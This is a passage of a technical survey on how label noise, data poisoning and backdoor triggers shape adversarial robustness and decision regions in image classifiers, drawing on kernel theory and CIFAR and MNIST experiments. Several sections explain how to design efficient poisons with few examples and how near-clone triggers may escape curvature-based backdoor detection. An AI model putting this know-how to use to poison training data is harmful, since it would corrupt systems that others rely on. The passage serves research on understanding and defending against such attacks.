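Sanyal and colleagues tested the connection between fitting wrong labels and adversarial error on a simplified version of MNIST. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, generated 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the examples in each class were nearly identical, so a four-layer network could not fit the wrong labels, and its adversarial error stayed low. With more pixel noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted all the labels. Its test error then stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, while its adversarial error rose considerably.

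Most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples of the opposite class in a two-dimensional projection of the network's features. This supports the idea of basins, but points that are close in the projection may not be close in image space. Later work measured margins directly in image space.

On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while test error rose much more slowly. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-121, an image network. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) reports that adversarial error on CIFAR-10 reached 80% at a perturbation of about 0.004 with 10% noise, and at 0.001 with 70% noise. However, Sanyal and colleagues note that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise alone would make them, and they attribute part of this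 vulnerability to decision boundaries that are too simple to keep a wide margin.

In another experiment they gave 15% of the MNIST training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them. A network trained adversarially, here against pixel perturbations instead of patches, misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which were randomly labelled. It still memorised most of the noise. About 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels would have been wrong, and the network fitted more than four-fifths of these.

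Adversarially trained networks also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labelled training images. On CIFAR-10, mild adversarial training lowered training accuracy from 99.98% to 97.23% and test accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77%. Sanyal and colleagues found misclassified test images that closely resembled the training images the network had failed to fit, which suggests that memorising rare examples had helped the ordinarily trained network.

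### Why tiny pockets do not explain the experiments

Paleka and Sanyal doubted that real data satisfy the conditions of the first theorem. On CIFAR-10, distances between images of different classes are similar to distances within a class, so balls that are both well filled and pure may not exist. Their own theorem drops both conditions. Take any bounded, closed set C that holds a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

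m ≥ (8N / (μη)) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 at radius ρ.

The proof uses only the more common class in C, which makes up at least half of the data there. It then discards the balls that contain too few examples of that class. The remaining balls hold at least half of that class's data, and each contains enough examples to receive a mislabelled one. These two halvings account for the factor of 1/4. With N = 100, μ = 0.9 and the same noise and δ as before, the theorem requires about 737,000 examples and guarantees an adversarial error of only 22.5%.

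Images require far more examples, because the number of balls grows exponentially with dimension. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need at least 10⁷⁸⁴ examples at a perturbation of 0.2 per pixel. A ball of radius 0.1 in this measure is a cube with sides of 0.2, so 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, would cover the space, but that is still an impossible number of examples. Yet the effect is clear in networks trained on about 50,000 images.

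One possible reason is that images occupy only a small part of the space and have fewer effective dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal checked this against the CIFAR-10 figures. If k is the effective dimension, a perturbation a quarter of the size should need 4ᵏ times as much noise to do the same damage. The actual increase was sevenfold, from 10% to 70%, which gives k ≈ 1.4. That seems too low, since CIFAR-10 images surely vary in more than two ways.

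No proof can close the gap without assumptions about the data or the learner. Paleka and Sanyal give an example with 1.01ᵈ training examples drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, which is about 19 trillion examples for d = 3,072. Random points on such a sphere are so far apart that a classifier can be wrong at every mislabelled example and still have almost no adversarial error at radii below 1/4.

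In experiments, memorising mislabelled images harms the robustness of real networks. This suggests that the misclassified regions around those images extend far, at least in some directions, because errors confined to tiny regions should do little harm.

Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line. Their classifier is wrong on the line only at the mislabelled points, but the region of error at each point widens just above the line, like the top of a T. Test accuracy stays high because ordinary inputs all lie on the line, but a small upward shift moves many of them into a region where the classifier is wrong.

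They saw something similar in a network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on 50 points in three dimensions with 10% of the labels flipped. The data hardly varied in the third coordinate, and a shift of 0.04 along that coordinate brought almost the whole plane into one class's decision region. This resembles the wedge in the three-coordinate backdoor example.

Recent work on regression, where labels are numbers, also finds that high dimension can protect an interpolating model. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that models that fit noisy labels exactly cannot be as robust as the best models that don't fit them exactly, unless perturbations are extremely small. The extra error depends on the largest label error among the training points within the perturbation radius r. With more data, more noisy labels fall within that radius,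 an effect Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size".

Serious damage begins when r is of order n^(−1/d). For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, this is 0.00002 of the input range in one dimension and 0.34 in ten. In a one-dimensional simulation with 80 training points, perturbations of up to 0.05 raised the error of an ordinary smoothing method from 0.072 to 0.158. The same perturbations raised the error of an interpolating method with weights like those of Belkin and colleagues from 0.093 to 0.827.

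In linear models, robustness depends on which of the possible fits training chooses. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the fit with the smallest weights is always vulnerable when overfitting is benign. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, showed that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still be close to the best possible robustness against moderate perturbations. This is compatible with the theorems about all interpolating classifiers, because those theorems require a very large number of examples in high dimension.

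### Where the wrong labels fall

The harm also depends on which examples have wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on human-annotated labels, about 9% of which were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. On both datasets, uniformly random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. The CIFAR-10 network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

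People tend to mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal found that the mislabelled images had above-average memorisation scores, which measure how much a network's performance on an example depends on having trained on it. An unusual image has few neighbours, so an error near it affects few other inputs.

An attacker could instead put wrong labels where inputs are crowded. Paleka and Sanyal compare random noise with a poisoner who inserts N mislabelled points where they cause the most adversarial error. They conclude that random noise at the same rate is nearly as harmful, in that it causes at least half as much adversarial error if the perturbation radius doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor.

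The constants make this less striking. Suppose a poisoner with 500 wrong labels among 50,000 examples can make half of all inputs vulnerable. For δ = 0.05, the theorem needs about 1.84 million examples to guarantee that 1% random label noise makes at least a quarter of inputs vulnerable. That noise would include about 18,400 wrong labels, about 37 times as many as the poisoner used.

### From noise to poisoning

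Sanyal and colleagues warn that someone could insert label noise into a dataset to make a model vulnerable without lowering its test accuracy. The theorems support such an attack, but the attacker must also perturb the input at test time. In a targeted attack like the one on the parrot, the photograph is unaltered, so it must itself lie in a region the model misclassifies, not just near one.

The theorems give no lower bound on the chance that a new, unaltered target is misclassified. A classifier that is wrong only at its mislabelled training points can have an adversarial error of 90% and still misclassify such a target with probability zero. With the 50 pockets in the first calculation, a randomly chosen target has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling into one. An attacker who could use wrong labels would put one on the target, but the clean-label rule excludes this trivial attack.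 When all the labels are correct, η is zero and both sample bounds become infinite.

Backdoors with wrong labels are closer to the theorems' assumptions, but adversarial error allows a different perturbation for every input, whereas a backdoor needs a single trigger that works on nearly all inputs.

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) studies an attacker who adds only correctly labelled examples. If the learner fits all its data, this attacker cannot increase its overall error by much, because the learner still has to fit the clean examples, but the attacker may be able to cause a particular mistake.

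Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, that the true label is positive above 0.5, and that the learner puts its boundary midway between the highest negative and the lowest positive example. If these are at 0.48 and 0.52, the boundary is at 0.50, and the learner correctly classifies a target at 0.505 as positive. The attacker adds an example at 0.499 with its correct label, negative. The boundary moves to 0.5095, so the learner classifies the target as negative, and accuracy falls by less than one percentage point if inputs are evenly spread. The learner has memorised no wrong label and formed no pocket. But the attack can only change the classification of targets between 0.50 and 0.51, where the clean examples did not determine the boundary's position.

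## Kernel models of a backdoor and their tests in deep networks

The theorems about label noise hold whatever the size of the misclassified region around a wrong label. In many kernel models that size depends on a single parameter, which makes it possible to calculate how far a poison's influence reaches. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The model's output at x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the n training examples,

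f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

and, with labels of +1 and −1, the sign of the output gives the class. Kernel ridge regression finds the weights by solving

(K + nλI)α = y,

where K contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples and y contains their labels. The ridge parameter λ controls how closely the model fits the labels. As λ approaches zero, the model interpolates.

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) summarises why very wide networks behave like kernel models. The gradient of a network's output with respect to its weights can serve as a list of features of the input. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues proved that this kernel stays constant during training if the layers are infinitely wide. Training such a network on squared error is therefore equivalent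 to kernel regression. The kernel of a finite network changes during training, so the equivalence is only approximate.

### The effect of identical poisons

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, uses kernel ridge regression to work out what m identical poisons do. They all sit at one point ζ and have the attacker's label y, so by symmetry they all receive the same weight a. For each poison, the equation above becomes

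(nλ + kζ·m)·a + (contribution of the clean examples) = y,

where kζ = k(ζ, ζ). Granziol assumes that the clean examples contribute nothing, which gives a = y/(nλ + kζ·m). If k₀ is the similarity between the poisons and a triggered input x₀, together they change the output there by

Δf(x₀) = k₀·y·m / (nλ + kζ·m).

With n = 50,000, λ = 0.001 (so nλ = 50) and k₀ = kζ = 1, the output changes by 0.17 with 10 poisons, 0.5 with 50 and 0.91 with 500. The effect is nearly proportional to the number of poisons at first and then levels off. It reaches half its maximum at m = nλ/kζ, which is 0.1% of the training set in this example. A model closer to interpolation needs far fewer poisons. With λ = 0.00001, one poison changes the output by 0.67.

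The assumption about clean examples poses a difficulty because the change in this formula never exceeds 1, so it cannot turn a confident output of −1 into a positive one. The formula describes a successful attack only if the clean data leave the output near zero at the triggered input.

Suppose instead that N clean examples with the opposite label lie so close to the poisons that all the similarities are about 1. Solving the equation with these examples included gives an output of

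y·(m − N) / (nλ + m + N).

With 500 poisons and no clean examples that the kernel treats as similar to them, the output in the attacker's favour is 0.91. It falls to 0.75 with 50 similar clean examples, to zero with 500 and to −0.32 with 1,000, where the attack fails. The attack therefore needs more poisons than similar clean examples, or a trigger large enough to separate the two.

### Length scale and trigger size

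Granziol analyses one kernel in detail. It is not the neural tangent kernel but the exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. The similarity is 0.995 at a tenth of the length scale, 0.61 at one length scale and 0.011 at three. A short length scale keeps the damage local, because clean inputs more than three length scales away feel about 1% of the effect or less. But it also requires the poison to lie closer to the input it should affect.

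A backdoor has to change the predictions for images with the trigger but not for the same images without it. Suppose a poison consists of image z plus the trigger, and the attacker later adds the trigger to image x. The trigger cancels in the difference between the two triggered images, so the distance between them is r = ‖x − z‖. If the trigger has size t and is perpendicular to x − z, the clean image x is √(r² + t²) from the poison. Under a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, the poison's influence on the clean image is then exp(−t²/2ℓ²) times its influence on the triggered one.

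To spare clean images, t should be about three length scales, and to affect triggered images, r should be at most about one. The trigger must therefore change an image more than replacing it with a different image would. A small sticker changes a photograph's pixels much less than that, so an exponential kernel on raw pixels is a poor model of a sticker backdoor. The model becomes plausible if distances are measured in a space where the trigger has a larger effect than everything else in the picture, such as the features of a poisoned network.

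### Near-clones and curvature

Granziol calls the case in which r is much smaller than ℓ the near-clone regime. He is interested in it because of a method that detects backdoors with the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. This matrix describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of image space, and its top eigenvector is the direction of strongest upward curvature. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) trained a linear classifier on MNIST after adding a small patch to 10% of the images outside the target class and relabelling them. The patch was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. The curvature with respect to the weights, which earlier work had examined, hardly changed.

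In the kernel model, the poisons contribute a curvature of

‖∇f(x₀)‖² = (r²/ℓ⁴)·Δf(x₀)²

at the triggered input. With ℓ = 1 and enough poisons to reach the maximum effect, a poison at r = 1 changes the output by 0.61 and contributes a curvature of 0.37. At r = 0.1, the change in output is 0.995 and the curvature is only 0.0099. Moving the poison closer makes the attack stronger and cuts this curvature by a factor of 37.

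With an exponential kernel, the model's output peaks around the poisons, and in the near-clone regime the triggered input lies at the top of this peak, where the slope is close to zero. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so no flat region can conceal a backdoor in it.

Granziol's result is narrower than the paper's conclusion that near-clone attacks are provably invisible to spectral detection. It concerns the curvature at the triggered input, but the hill still slopes away from its top, most steeply one length scale out. It also covers only one of the two terms in the Hessian, leaving out (f − y)∇²f. With 500 poisons, λ = 0.001 and the attacker's label as y, this second term is about 0.083 at the top of the hill, roughly ten times the first term at r = 0.1. The total curvature therefore does not vanish, although the second term would not reveal the shape of the trigger because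 it is nearly the same in every direction.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Granziol tested the theory by training 110-layer residual networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The trigger was a small L shape near a corner, and he labelled the poisoned images as class 0. He varied the poison fraction, mostly between 0.1% and 3%, and measured the attack success rate and the overlap between the trigger and the top eigenvector. He also tested a penalty on input gradients, which weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy.

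In Granziol's main experiments, the program made a new choice of which images to poison each time it loaded them. At a poison fraction of 1%, about 60% of the images outside class 0 would carry the trigger at least once in 90 passes through the data. An attacker would need access to the training pipeline to poison images this way. Granziol repeated the experiment with a fixed set of poisoned images, which someone who only contributes data could supply. The attack was slightly less successful, but the results were similar.

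Attack success rose with the poison fraction, and the attack worked at fractions too small for the trigger to appear in the top eigenvector. Granziol and Flynn had already seen attacks work at such fractions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is consistent with the near-clone theory but is weak evidence for it. Curvature grows with the square of the change in output, so a small change can flip predictions while the curvature it produces is still below that of the clean data.

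With fixed poisons, the overlap sometimes fell again at larger poison fractions while the attack continued to work. Granziol found that the trigger then overlapped with other eigenvectors instead. On CIFAR-10 with 2% poisons, for example, it matched the second eigenvector best. A detector that checks only the first eigenvector can therefore miss a trigger that is still visible in the curvature.

He also looked for near-clones in the features that feed the network's last layer. At a poison fraction of 1% on CIFAR-10, the average clean image of each of the other nine classes was between 5.1 and 6.2 units from that of class 0. Adding the trigger reduced this distance to between 1.1 and 1.8 units, less than the spread of class 0's own images (2.2). The triggered images in every class were also more tightly clustered than the clean ones.

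In pixel space, the triggered images stayed among the clean images of their original class. A compact region of feature space can thus correspond to a scattered region of image space, made up of all images that contain the trigger, rather than a small pocket around each poison.

The feature measurements only partly confirm the near-clone theory. The last layer can label triggered images as class 0 only if their features lie on that class's side of the boundary, so any successful backdoor would move the features in roughly this direction. Granziol does not estimate a length scale for the trained network, and "near" has no definite meaning without one. Closeness in feature space also does not guarantee low curvature in image space. By the chain rule, the slope depends on how strongly the features respond to pixel changes, and that response can be large.

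### A linear model with random data

Granziol and Flynn analyse a simpler model, linear ridge regression, which keeps the influence of the clean data. The inputs are random vectors, half labelled +1 and half −1. The labels have no relation to the inputs, so the trigger is the only pattern to learn. The attacker adds a trigger of length α to a share θ of the examples and changes their labels from −1 to +1.

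Without regularisation, and with a large amount of data, the average output on a new triggered input is

α²θ / (1 + α²θ).

Granziol and Flynn give twice this value, but that would allow the average output to exceed 1, which is the poisons' label. Their formula for the spread of the outputs agrees with the expression above. The 1 in the denominator comes from the variation of the clean data along the trigger direction, which the kernel formula leaves out.

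The attack succeeds when the output is positive. For a dataset with the proportions of MNIST, about 0.013 input dimensions per example, and α = 3, the model gives these success rates:

| Poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 53% |
| 0.2% | 56% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 3% | 94% |
| 10% | 99% |

Doubling the share at first doubles the gain over 50%, but the curve later flattens. Granziol and Flynn report a similar steep rise and plateau for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with triggers of different sizes.

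That agreement is loose, since almost any model in which success saturates would produce such a curve. The prediction of a linear rise is more distinctive, and their own CIFAR results do not support it. In one series of runs, a poison fraction equivalent to about 5 images gave a success rate of 2%, 15 images gave 51%, 50 gave 70% and 500 gave 90%. Tripling the poisons from 5 to 15 raised the success rate about 25-fold, which looks more like a threshold. The random labels in the linear model probably explain the difference. They keep its clean output close to zero, so a slight push flips some predictions, whereas a network that has learned its task starts out confident in the correct class.

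Another prediction is that stronger regularisation can help the attacker. As in the kernel formula, a larger λ always reduces the change in output. But here it also reduces the random variation in the output, and the success rate depends on the ratio between the two. Ridge regression shrinks weights least along directions in which the data vary most. The poisons add variation along the trigger direction, so the trigger's weight shrinks less than the others.

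The predicted effect is small. With 1% of the data poisoned, raising λ from 0 to 1 roughly halves the average output, yet the attack's success rate rises from 75.8% to 76.8%. The success rate does not exceed about 78%, however large λ becomes. Granziol and Flynn also found that stronger weight decay tended to help the attack on CIFAR-10 at ordinary learning rates and low poison fractions. They acknowledge that their theory does not extend to deep networks, so the match may be a coincidence.

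### Backdoors with a handful of poisons

Hayase and Oh used the neural tangent kernel to design poisons. Huang and colleagues had described two nested optimisations, and Hayase and Oh replaced the inner one, which trains the network, with the exact solution of kernel regression. They trained a network on clean data, computed its kernel, and adjusted a few images with the target label until the kernel model misclassified triggered inputs but still did well on clean ones. Then they trained an actual network on the clean data plus these poisons.

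The task was to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, using about 8,000 training images. The trigger was a pattern of faint stripes. The table gives attack success rates on test images. The ordinary poisons are random images with the trigger and the target label.

| Poisons | Kernel model, designed poisons | Network, designed poisons | Network, ordinary poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
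| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Without poisons, the network gave the attacker's label to 5.5% of triggered images. It took about 300 ordinary poisons to raise this rate to 89%, and the designed poisons were much more efficient. But the kernel model greatly overestimated the effect of one or three poisons on the network.

For a single poison p and no ridge penalty, Hayase and Oh give the exact change in output at a triggered input a, with the clean data included:

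Δf(a) = [⟨φ(p), φ(a)⟩⊥ / ⟨φ(p), φ(p)⟩⊥] · (y − f(p)).

Here φ gives an input's features, f(p) is the clean model's output for the poison, and ⊥ restricts the inner products to the part of the features that the clean data leave undetermined. If the clean output is −1 and the poison's label is +1, the last factor is 2, which is enough to flip a confident prediction.

In the earlier example with three coordinates, the undetermined part is x₃. For a triggered input with x₃ = 1, moving the poison from x₃ = 1 to x₃ = 0.5 raises the ratio in brackets from 1 to 2. A poison closer to the clean data is therefore stronger, because fitting it takes a steeper slope. Flynn and colleagues found that regularisation limits this gain. Consistent with this analysis, the designed poisons had fainter stripes than the test-time trigger, and the stripes became fainter as the number of poisons fell.

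Granziol's poisons sit close to the triggered inputs and create a hill with a flat top, whereas Hayase and Oh's sit close to clean images of the other class and create a steep slope that extends far away. The difference comes from the kernels. Similarity under Granziol's exponential kernel decays with distance, while Hayase and Oh conjecture that a training point's influence under the neural tangent kernel increases with distance.

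They compared the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, whose influence also dies away, by optimising poisons directly against each kernel on the truck and deer images. One poison was enough to backdoor the neural tangent kernel on all the training images, while ten poisons backdoored the Laplace kernel on only 11% of them. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases.

An artificial example shows the geometric difference between the Laplace kernel and the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network. Clean points lie at whole-number positions from −100 to 100 along two parallel lines, one for each class. The trigger shifts a point by 1 in a third direction, and the attacker adds one poisoned point at position 0. With the Laplace kernel, the poison flips one triggered point and has a negligible effect beyond position 10. With the neural tangent kernel, it makes the trigger work along the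 entire line. The Laplace kernel forms something like the small region that the geometric explanation proposes, but such a region makes a poor backdoor because the trigger works only near the poison.

However, this contrast arises only when inputs differ in length, as they do in this example. Earlier work showed that for inputs of equal length, the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network is equivalent to a Laplace kernel.

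Hayase and Oh also trained ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, to distinguish two ImageNet classes. When they trained it from scratch, one designed poison made it misclassify all 50 triggered test images, and one ordinary poison made it misclassify 46% of them. Without poisons, it misclassified 10%. A single poison of either kind failed against a pretrained version, but ten designed poisons made it misclassify 96% of the images. Training from scratch makes clean-label attacks harder, but it gave no protection here against a backdoor with wrong labels.

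### Where trained networks depart from a fixed kernel

If a network behaved like a fixed kernel, its kernel before training would predict the effect of poisons as well as its kernel afterwards. Hayase and Oh tested this by designing ten poisons with each of three kernels. Poisons designed with the kernel of the network after training on clean data had an attack success rate of 72.1% on the real network, compared with 23.1% for the kernel of the infinitely wide network and 11.3% for the kernel of the finite network at its random starting weights. All three sets of poisons worked on the kernel models they were designed for, so the failures occurred in the transfer to the real network.

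Attack success increased sharply when the kernel was computed after the first pass through the data, and it continued to improve with kernels from later stages until training had converged. A kernel can therefore describe how a trained network responds to a few new examples, but its features come from training, which the infinite-width theory leaves out. To use this method, an attacker needs a good substitute for the victim's trained network.

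Kernel ridge regression has a single solution, so in this model the learning rate should matter only if training stops too early. Granziol and Flynn found that raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.03 increased attack success on CIFAR-10 from 2.4% to 77.2% at a poison fraction of 0.1%. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 88.9%. At a poison fraction of 1%, attack success rose only from 90.2% to 95.4%. Incomplete training may account for part of this, but the results suggest that the way a network trains matters most when poisons are scarce.

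Seddik and Seddik's theory offers a reason. In their model, training turns the adjustable feature towards the trigger, which makes a backdoor easier to plant. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically overlaps with the trigger by only about 1.8%. By their formula, a frozen feature with so little overlap would help the attacker only if fewer than about one example in nine million were poisoned.

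In the MNIST comparison with 1% poisoned data and a weak trigger, the attack success rate was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. The model without feature learning was also worse at the ordinary task, with 85% clean accuracy compared with 97%. In addition, a wide network has many frozen features, which together can represent a detector that a single frozen feature cannot. The comparison therefore probably overstates the disadvantage of a fixed kernel.

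## Measurements of decision regions in trained networks

In kernel models, a poison's influence can fade within a short distance or extend far along the trigger direction. Only measurement can show what happens in a trained network, but nobody can map its decision regions in full. For CIFAR-10, a grid with just two values per coordinate would have 2³⁰⁷² points, about 10⁹²⁵. Researchers therefore examine slices of input space or measure the distance from particular images to the boundary.

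### Slices, distances and exact partitions

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plot a network's labels on the plane through three training images. They chose such planes because decision regions have an interesting structure only near real images. A DenseNet, for example, classified every image they made of random pixels as a bird.

The fragmentation score is the number of connected single-label regions in a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. The reproducibility score is the share of points in such planes that two networks label the same way.

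A plane covers very little of a 3,072-dimensional space. Two regions that look separate in the plane may connect outside it, so the score can exaggerate fragmentation. The score can also miss pockets, because a pocket around a fourth training image does not appear unless it reaches the plane.

Another method starts at an image and moves in a random direction until the predicted label changes. Random directions rarely lead to the nearest part of the boundary. If the boundary is flat and a distance d away, a path at an angle θ to the shortest one reaches it after d/cos θ. In 3,072 dimensions, the magnitude of cos θ is typically about 0.018, so the measured distance is about 55d. An image can therefore have a large margin in random directions even when the boundary is very close to it.

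In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the smallest change to each that altered its label, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions in between. It is therefore normal for an image to lie close to the boundary in dozens of directions in a cleanly trained network, and this is not a sign of memorisation.

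At every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary of a round pocket would curve towards the image in every direction. However, they studied ordinary test images, so pockets could still exist around memorised training images.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact decision boundary of a ReLU network within a two-dimensional slice of its input space. A ReLU unit is linear on either side of the point where it switches on, so a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided pieces and is linear within each. *SplineCam* computes these pieces within the slice, one layer at a time. The units of the first layer cut the slice into polygons along straight lines. Within each polygon, the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines, which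 cut it into smaller polygons, and so on through the layers. In the final polygons, the decision boundary is a straight line wherever it appears.

Unlike a grid of sample points, this method cannot miss a small region in the slice. It is slow for large networks, taking about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces in a network with 138 million parameters. The number of pieces is also a poor measure of the number of decision regions, since many neighbouring pieces can have the same label. On one slice through MNIST, a convolutional network had 8,814 pieces and a fully connected network of similar size had 318.

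### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, test error first falls, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. In deep networks, the error often falls again once the network is large enough to fit the whole training set, a size called the interpolation threshold. This behaviour is called double descent, and the error peaks near the threshold, between the two descents.

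Somepalli and colleagues used it to study how decision regions change with capacity. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of filters per layer through a width parameter k, from 1 to the standard 64. They trained one set of networks on the original labels and another on labels of which a random 20% were wrong. Each network trained for 4,000 passes through the data at a low learning rate, so that even the widths that were hard to train would converge.

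With 20% label noise, test error reached a minimum at k = 4, peaked at about k = 10 and then fell steadily. The planes through three correctly labelled images changed along with it:

- At k = 4, the network in their main example fitted only one of the three images, and its confidence was low.
- At k = 10, it fitted all three, but the plane broke up into many small, irregular regions.
- At k = 20, there was less fragmentation and the boundaries were becoming smooth.
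- At k = 64, the regions were few and smooth.

The fragmentation score confirmed this over many planes, peaking sharply near k = 10. With the original labels, the score had a smaller peak near k = 7, although test error did not show a clear double descent.

The fragments also changed from one training run to the next. Reproducibility was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped near the threshold. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a related pattern on 100,000 synthetic images from a generative model. Networks from two runs of the same training classified more of these images differently when the training labels were noisy, and fewer when the network was a wide ResNet.

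Even in wide networks, training leaves the classification of much of the space between images undetermined. According to the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, separately trained standard ResNet-18 networks agreed on 96% of CIFAR-10 test images but on only 84% of points in planes through sets of images. An attacker who relies on a particular fragment of a decision region therefore can't count on the victim's network having it too.

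### Regions around mislabelled images

Somepalli and colleagues also plotted planes through two correctly labelled images of cars and one mislabelled image of a car. At k = 10, the network gave the mislabelled image its wrong label, but the image lay very close to the edge of its region. At k = 64, the image lay in the middle of a region with smooth edges.

Somepalli and colleagues considered two explanations for the peak in test error. The errors might come from the regions around mislabelled images, in which case those regions should shrink as the error falls again, or from fragments that the network does not need to fit its training data. To choose between these explanations, the researchers measured the distance to the decision boundary (the margin) in ten random directions for each of 5,000 images. As width increased from k = 10, the median margin grew for both correctly labelled and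 mislabelled images, though it was much smaller for the mislabelled ones. Since test error fell while the regions around mislabelled images grew, the researchers attributed the peak mainly to the unnecessary fragments.

Larger regions of error can accompany better accuracy, because ordinary images occupy so little of the input space that a region's volume has almost no bearing on accuracy. If a region's margin grows by 1% in every direction, its volume grows by a factor of 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 19 trillion.

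The threshold is less sharply defined than k = 10 suggests. With label noise, networks of that width still failed to fit some mislabelled images, and only wider networks reached zero training error. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, placed the threshold for ResNet-18 higher, at k = 18 with 20% label noise, and test error peaked below that width. Fragmentation is therefore worst in networks that are just large enough, or slightly too small, to fit every wrong label.

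Gamba and colleagues instead tested the regions by making copies of each training image with progressively less fine detail and measuring how well the network's output on them matched the image's training label. They mainly used simple convolutional networks without the usual regularisation, again with 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Near the threshold, the loss rose steeply with distance from a training image, especially a mislabelled one. The widest networks confidently gave the altered copies of a mislabelled image its wrong label too.

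These results contradict a common picture of overfitting, in which a large model follows the true pattern except for a narrow spike at each wrong label. However, the altered copies closely resembled the originals, so the smooth neighbourhoods may not extend to other ordinary images.

Gamba and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. As the networks grew past the threshold and became smoother, test error fell for the untouched classes, but the second descent disappeared for the corrupted ones. Extra capacity makes a network fit its labels more smoothly whether or not they are correct. Networks trained on entirely random labels also became smoother with width, although their test accuracy stayed close to chance.

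The geometric explanation therefore needs correcting. Strongly overparameterised networks do form regions around memorised points, as it proposes, but these regions are fairly smooth and grow as the network gets wider. Small, jagged regions occur mainly in networks near the interpolation threshold. Spare capacity can still limit the damage to a few ordinary inputs, but apparently not by making the region around each mislabelled point very small.

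### Flat in features, complicated in pixels

A network's boundary can look very different in its last layer of features. Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, trained VGG19, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with the original labels, then projected the features of the cats and dogs onto the two directions in which they varied most. When the network had fitted slightly more than 99% of the training data, the boundary in this projection had a complicated shape. By the end of training, it was almost a straight line, and the first direction alone separated all the training cats from the training dogs.

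The boundary between any two classes is exactly flat in the full feature space, even early in training, because the last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. The complicated shapes appear in the two-dimensional projection, where cats and dogs still overlap. Beyond this flatness, Yao's result shows that training eventually moves the two classes so far apart that a single direction separates them. Ordinary test images were not separated as well, and the network classified only about 87% of test cats correctly.

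A flat boundary in feature space can correspond to many boundaries in pixel space because the earlier layers fold the space. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a layer maps x to 1 − |2x − 1|. This folds the interval in half, so 0.25 and 0.75 both land on 0.5. If the last layer puts its only boundary at 0.5, the original interval has two boundary points and three decision regions. A second folding layer gives four boundary points, and ten layers give 1,024. Similarly, a network can create an isolated region around a mislabelled image by moving the image's features across a flat boundary.

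Networks seem to differ in how far they move these features. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (Gu, Zheng and Aste, 2023) compared each mislabelled training image with the correctly labelled training images whose features were closest to its own. In wide fully connected networks trained on 4,000 MNIST images, most of these neighbours belonged to the image's true class for nearly all mislabelled images. In wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the same was true for about 60% of them. These networks had fitted the wrong labels, but the features of many mislabelled images were still close to those of their true class.

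In a space with hundreds of features, each mislabelled image can stick out of its cluster in its own direction, where a flat boundary can cut it off, even though such a boundary cannot surround a point in the middle of a cluster. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found further evidence that much of this separation happens in the last layer. They compared networks by checking whether test images that were close neighbours in one network's features were also close in another's. In wide networks of the same two types, moderate label noise hardly changed these relationships in the hidden features but clearly changed them in the class scores that the last layer computes.

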